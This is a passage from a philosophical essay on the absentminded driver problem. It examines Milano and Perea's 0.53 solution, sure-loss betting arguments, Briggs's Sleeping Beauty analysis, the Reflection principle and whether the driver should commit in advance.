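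Milano and Perea acknowledge that their answer agrees with Schwarz's evidential thirder, but they say they reach it by different reasoning, without putting counterfactual information in the states or depending on evidential decision theory. They are right about the states. Their independence from evidential decision theory is harder to accept, because they weight each destination by its probability conditional on the chosen π, which is how that theory values an act. When their driver switches π from 2/3 to 0.53, his belief that he is at the first exit rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and the calculation uses the new figure. But if he is at the second exit, no choice he makes now can put him back at the first. A causal reasoner could accept all six states and the same update, but would keep the probability of being at the first exit at 0.60 while comparing options.

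They could reply that the driver chooses π only once, for the whole trip, so his choice does affect whether he reaches the second exit. But a driver who chooses only once must do so at the first exit or earlier, and there the best π is 2/3. Schwarz's 2008 draft suggests another reply. If the driver asks which probability he would choose at any exit, including this one, even a causal theorist shouldn't hold that probability fixed while varying his present choice. This may work for the present exit and a later one. To get 0.53, however, the probability must also vary at an exit he may already have passed, and his present choice is only evidence of what he did there.

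## Sure-loss bets, changes of plan and commitment

Milano and Perea also defend their way of updating by arguing that a driver who updates in any other way will accept bets that lose him money wherever his trip ends.

### One bet in the bar and one at every exit

A bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every exit he reaches. The bets are on whether the trip ends safely (at home or at the motel) or in the disastrous area. On a safe trip he reaches two exits, so he takes the second bet twice without realising it, whereas he takes it only once on a trip to the disastrous area. The bets form a Dutch strategy if he is willing to take each one when it is offered and he loses money overall wherever the trip ends.

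Let p be his belief in the bar that the trip will end safely, and q his belief in this at an exit, both strictly between 0 and 1. Milano and Perea prove that he is immune to all schemes of this form exactly when

q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

The odds of a safe trip must therefore be twice as high at an exit as they were in the bar. In the six-state model, p is π and q is 2π/(1 + π), which meets this condition. If π = 2/3, the odds rise from 2 to 4, so q is 0.8.

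One half of the proof is short. Suppose the first bet pays a if the trip is safe and b if not, and the second pays c and d. The driver accepts them if pa + (1 − p)b and qc + (1 − q)d are both positive. Divide the first expression by 1 − p and the second by 1 − q, replace q/(1 − q) with 2p/(1 − p), and add the results:

(a + 2c) × p/(1 − p) + (b + d) > 0.

The driver's total is a + 2c on a safe trip and b + d on a trip to the disastrous area, so the two totals cannot both be negative. For the other half, Milano and Perea construct a losing pair of bets for every q that breaks the condition.

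Suppose a driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, and his belief in a safe trip stays at 2/3 when he sees an exit. This is true of the imaging driver and of the driver who gives all the weight to time 1 in trips to the disastrous area. The following bets guarantee him a loss.

| | Safe trip | Disastrous area | Expected value when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, in the bar | 2 | −3.5 | 0.17 |
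| Bet 2, at each exit | −1.25 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Total for the trip | −0.5 | −0.5 | |

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described "a sort of 'money pump'" against Z-consistent beliefs, which count trips instead of exits. They used their Example 5, with one decision point on the left and two on the right. An agent who always continues has a Z-consistent belief of 1/2 that he is on the left, so he will accept a deal that pays him $1.10 if he is on the left and costs him $1 if he is not. But on the right he accepts it twice, so he has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

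That is a bad gamble but not yet a certain loss. An additional bet, offered before the start, makes the loss certain. It costs him $1.50 if the chance move is left and pays him $1.60 if it is right. He values this bet at 5 cents, so he accepts it and loses 40 cents overall in either case.

The bookmaker must not mislead the driver about when the second bet is on offer. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, requires that the agent would still accept the bets if she knew how the scheme worked. A bookmaker who secretly offered the second bet only at the first exit could guarantee a loss even for a driver with q = 0.8. But if the driver knew this, he could infer from the offer that he was at the first exit, and q would fall to 2/3. Briggs rejects a scheme that Joseph Halpern proposed against thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem on the same grounds. Christopher Hitchcock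 solved this by having the bookmaker sleep and wake alongside Beauty, so that he knows no more than she does. In the driver's case, the bookmaker could be a passenger who is equally absentminded.

### What the theorem does not settle

Milano and Perea call their condition Bayesian updating, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule alone. If the driver starts with weight γ on time 1 in trips to the disastrous area and then updates by Bayes' rule, his odds of a safe trip are multiplied by 1/γ. Only γ = 1/2 gives the factor of 2. The betting argument therefore supports both equal time weights and Bayes' rule, the two assumptions behind 0.53.

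However, the theorem does not show that the driver has learned anything. Piccione and Rubinstein's long-run-share rule also gives q = 0.8 when π is 2/3, because the driver has a 0.6 probability of being at the first exit, where his chance of a safe trip is 2/3, and a 0.4 probability of being at the second, where a safe trip is certain. Aumann and colleagues accept this belief but deny that he has received any news.

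The theorem does not favour any value of π either. It constrains how the two beliefs are related, given the driver's plan. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and believes q = 0.8 at an exit meets the condition, as does one who continues with probability 0.53 and believes q = 0.69. Milano and Perea say that their solution is the only plan that is both optimal at an exit and immune to Dutch strategies. Immunity does not exclude 2/3, so that claim depends on their account of what is optimal at an exit.

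That account treats the other exit differently from the theorem. In the theorem, when the bookmaker offers the second bet, the driver counts only what he would win or lose on it now. Milano and Perea say this is because he has no immediate control over his betting at the other time. Yet they have him choose π as if it applied at both exits, even though he has no more control over his past driving than over his past betting.

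Suppose he evaluated bets in the same way as π. Let π be 2/3 and q be 0.8, and consider this pair of bets.

| | Safe trip | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, in the bar | −1.1 | 3.4 |
| Bet 2, at each exit | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Total for the trip | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The driver accepts the first bet, which is worth 0.4 to him in the bar. If he values the second bet alone, it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.3, so he refuses it and avoids a sure loss. But if he holds the same belief and reasons that on a safe trip he takes the second bet at both exits, it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.1, so he accepts it. He then loses 0.1 wherever he ends up.

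### Counting the second exit twice

Briggs found the same pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Causal halfers and evidential thirders are open to Dutch strategies, but causal thirders and evidential halfers are not. Briggs's strategy against an evidential thirder starts with a Sunday bet that pays about $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails. At each waking, Beauty is then offered a bet that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. With small sweeteners she accepts every bet, because she expects to collect the $5 twice if the coin landed tails. She loses about $5 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

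Her mistake, if it is one, is to count the second waking twice. It has already raised her belief in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and she then also doubles her winnings on tails. The driver's case is similar. In the bar, the odds of a safe trip are 2 to 1. Counting the second exit once, either in his belief or in his stakes, gives 4 to 1, the right rate for a bet he takes at every exit. If he counts it in both, he bets as if the rate were 8 to 1.

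Briggs's proof assumes that accepting a bet tells the agent nothing about the outcome she is betting on. This holds for side bets about the trip but not for the choice of π, which affects where the trip ends. A result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer also covers that choice. As *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* reports it, every optimal plan is stable for an evidential agent with halfer beliefs, and every plan stable for that agent is also stable for a causal agent with thirder beliefs.

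The converse does not always hold. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns 5 only if she chooses left once and right once at two points she cannot tell apart. A plan to choose a third option earns 0, but it is stable for the causal thirder because she cannot earn the 5 by changing only one choice. Randomising equally between left and right would give an expected payoff of 5/4.

The driver's problem has no such trap. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) study how much players would gain by remembering everything (the driver would get 4 instead of 4/3). They note that when a player has only one information set, as the driver does, the evidential halfer's stable plans are exactly the optimal ones. The causal thirder's only stable plan here is also the optimal one, π = 2/3, because the slope of 4π − 3π² is zero only there and neither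 endpoint is stable.

The results for the driver can be set out together. The causal halfer's figure of 0.74 is a calculation from Z-consistent beliefs.

| Beliefs at an exit | Exits at which a choice counts | Safe from the two-bet schemes? | Stable or best π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | The present one | Yes | 2/3 |
| Thirder | Both | No | 0.53 |
| Halfer | The present one | No | 0.74 |
| Halfer | Both | Yes | 2/3 |

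The two combinations that avoid sure-loss bets also lead to the best plan. Milano and Perea's driver fits the first row when he bets and the second row when he drives.

Later work has mostly adopted the first row for practical reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* looks for plans that are stable for a causal agent because finding the best plan can be computationally intractable. On its benchmark problems, a commercial solver, which guarantees the best plan, finishes only on tiny cases. The paper still describes the debate over decision theories and beliefs as ongoing.

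### A defence of the evidential thirder

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that neither Briggs's bets nor Paul Christiano's related charge of double counting is a reason to give up the combination in the second row. In Christiano's example, you think a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. You should now presumably bet at odds of 99 to 1. But suppose many copies of you face the same choice, and you care about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see this report as would see it if the statement were false. An evidential agent who updates on the report and then also counts the copies would accept odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1.

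DiGiovanni replies that the right choice depends on when the agent can make it. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and will commit to taking only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she should do what is best according to her present beliefs. She shouldn't refuse the second bet just because the pair looked bad on Sunday, since she is no longer in that position. DiGiovanni also thinks it "bizarrely ad hoc" to choose a rule for forming beliefs based on one's decision theory.

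Halfer beliefs don't always protect an evidential agent from a sure loss either. DiGiovanni cites a case of Conitzer's in which people make the same choices without having the same evidence, and an evidential halfer can be led into such a loss. The driver's two exits look identical, so he has the same evidence at both and this problem doesn't arise.

This defence could help Milano and Perea, but they would have to give up their own argument. If sure losses over time don't count against an agent's way of choosing, it is hard to see why they should count against imaging. DiGiovanni's agent also commits to the best plan whenever possible, which Milano and Perea are reluctant to let the driver do.

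### Is it rational to change the plan?

Milano and Perea hold that a driver who planned in the bar to continue with probability 2/3, but prefers 0.53 at an exit, is not inconsistent. He has ruled out a state and updated by Bayes' rule, and his new preference follows from his new belief. They therefore call the change time consistent, using the term more loosely than Piccione and Rubinstein do.

The plan to continue with probability 0.53 fails Piccione and Rubinstein's stricter standard. If the driver holds fixed his belief of 0.65 that he is at the first exit, he does best to lower the probability of continuing to about 0.40, which raises his expected payoff from 1.67 to 1.70. The plan also fails modified multiself consistency. If he changes only his present choice, continuing is worth 1.93 and leaving 1.38, so he should continue for certain rather than with a lower probability.

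Rabinowicz also denies that the driver is irrational, but for a different reason. As Milano and Perea describe his view, the driver's situation changes at an exit because he realises that he may already have passed one, in which case he can no longer carry out his strategy at both. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* concludes that the danger of the driver going back on his plan is "only apparent". This conclusion is closer to the view of Aumann and colleagues than to that of Milano and Perea, whose driver does have a reason to depart from 2/3.

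In the bar, the driver is only 67% confident of a safe trip, yet he knows he will soon be 80% confident. This seems to violate the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, if you suppose you will later believe something to degree r, then on that supposition you should believe it to degree r now.

Milano and Perea reply that Reflection does not apply here. They draw on work by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who show that Reflection can fail for a time that is not a stopping time. A stopping time is a moment whose arrival you can recognise, such as your son's first birthday or the first time a coin you are watching lands heads. "When I reach the first exit" is the only exit time that the driver can be sure will come, but it is not a stopping time, because he won't know that it has arrived. If he did know, his beliefs and his choice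 would change.

This seems right about the beliefs. The driver's 0.8 is an average of 2/3 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so it is too high at the first exit, which he reaches on every trip. He has no reason to adopt it in the bar. But the same fact gives him a reason not to leave the choice of π to his later self, who will act on that average.

Briggs treats a violation of Reflection as self-doubt rather than incoherence. That description fits a driver who sees nothing wrong with how he will reason later but would still prefer not to rely on that reasoning.

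### Committing in the bar

Piccione and Rubinstein thought that if the driver could bind himself in the bar to a continuation probability, committing to the best plan was "obviously the normative rule". In their later reply to critics (1997), they said that the usual model leaves open, among other questions, whether a decision maker can change his strategy while carrying it out and whether he can then change it again.

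Milano and Perea think that neither commitment seems rational. If the driver binds himself to 2/3, he will regret it at an exit, and if he binds himself to 0.53, he chooses a plan that looks worse to him now. They compare him with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the sirens to make him irrational. The driver expects to update correctly, so he cannot give the same reason for binding himself. They also say that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a Dutch strategy, but their own theorem implies that it would not if he believes q = 0.8 at an exit.

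Milano and Perea allow that if the driver has to choose in advance and cannot change his mind on the road, he should continue with probability 2/3. If he is free to choose at an exit, he should continue with probability 0.53. This leaves the case in which he may commit but does not have to. If he stays free, he knows in the bar that he will use 0.53 and average about 1.275 per trip, whereas binding himself to 2/3 would give him 1.333. Judged by the story's payoffs, he should be willing to give up as much as 0.058 to be bound. The prospect of regret does not change this unless regret itself lowers his payoff, and the story's payoffs don't include regret.

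Over 900 trips, the driver who uses 0.53 earns about 1,148 in total, compared with 1,200 for the driver who keeps to 2/3. Yet at an exit he values his trip at 1.67 instead of 1.6. This value is the trip's payoff averaged over all the exits he sees. Only trips that reach the second exit pay anything, and each of them is counted at both exits, so the average is twice his total earnings divided by the number of exits. Switching from 2/3 to 0.53 reduces his earnings by about 4%, but he reaches the second exit less often, so the number of exits falls by about 8%, from 1,500 to about 1,375, and the average rises.
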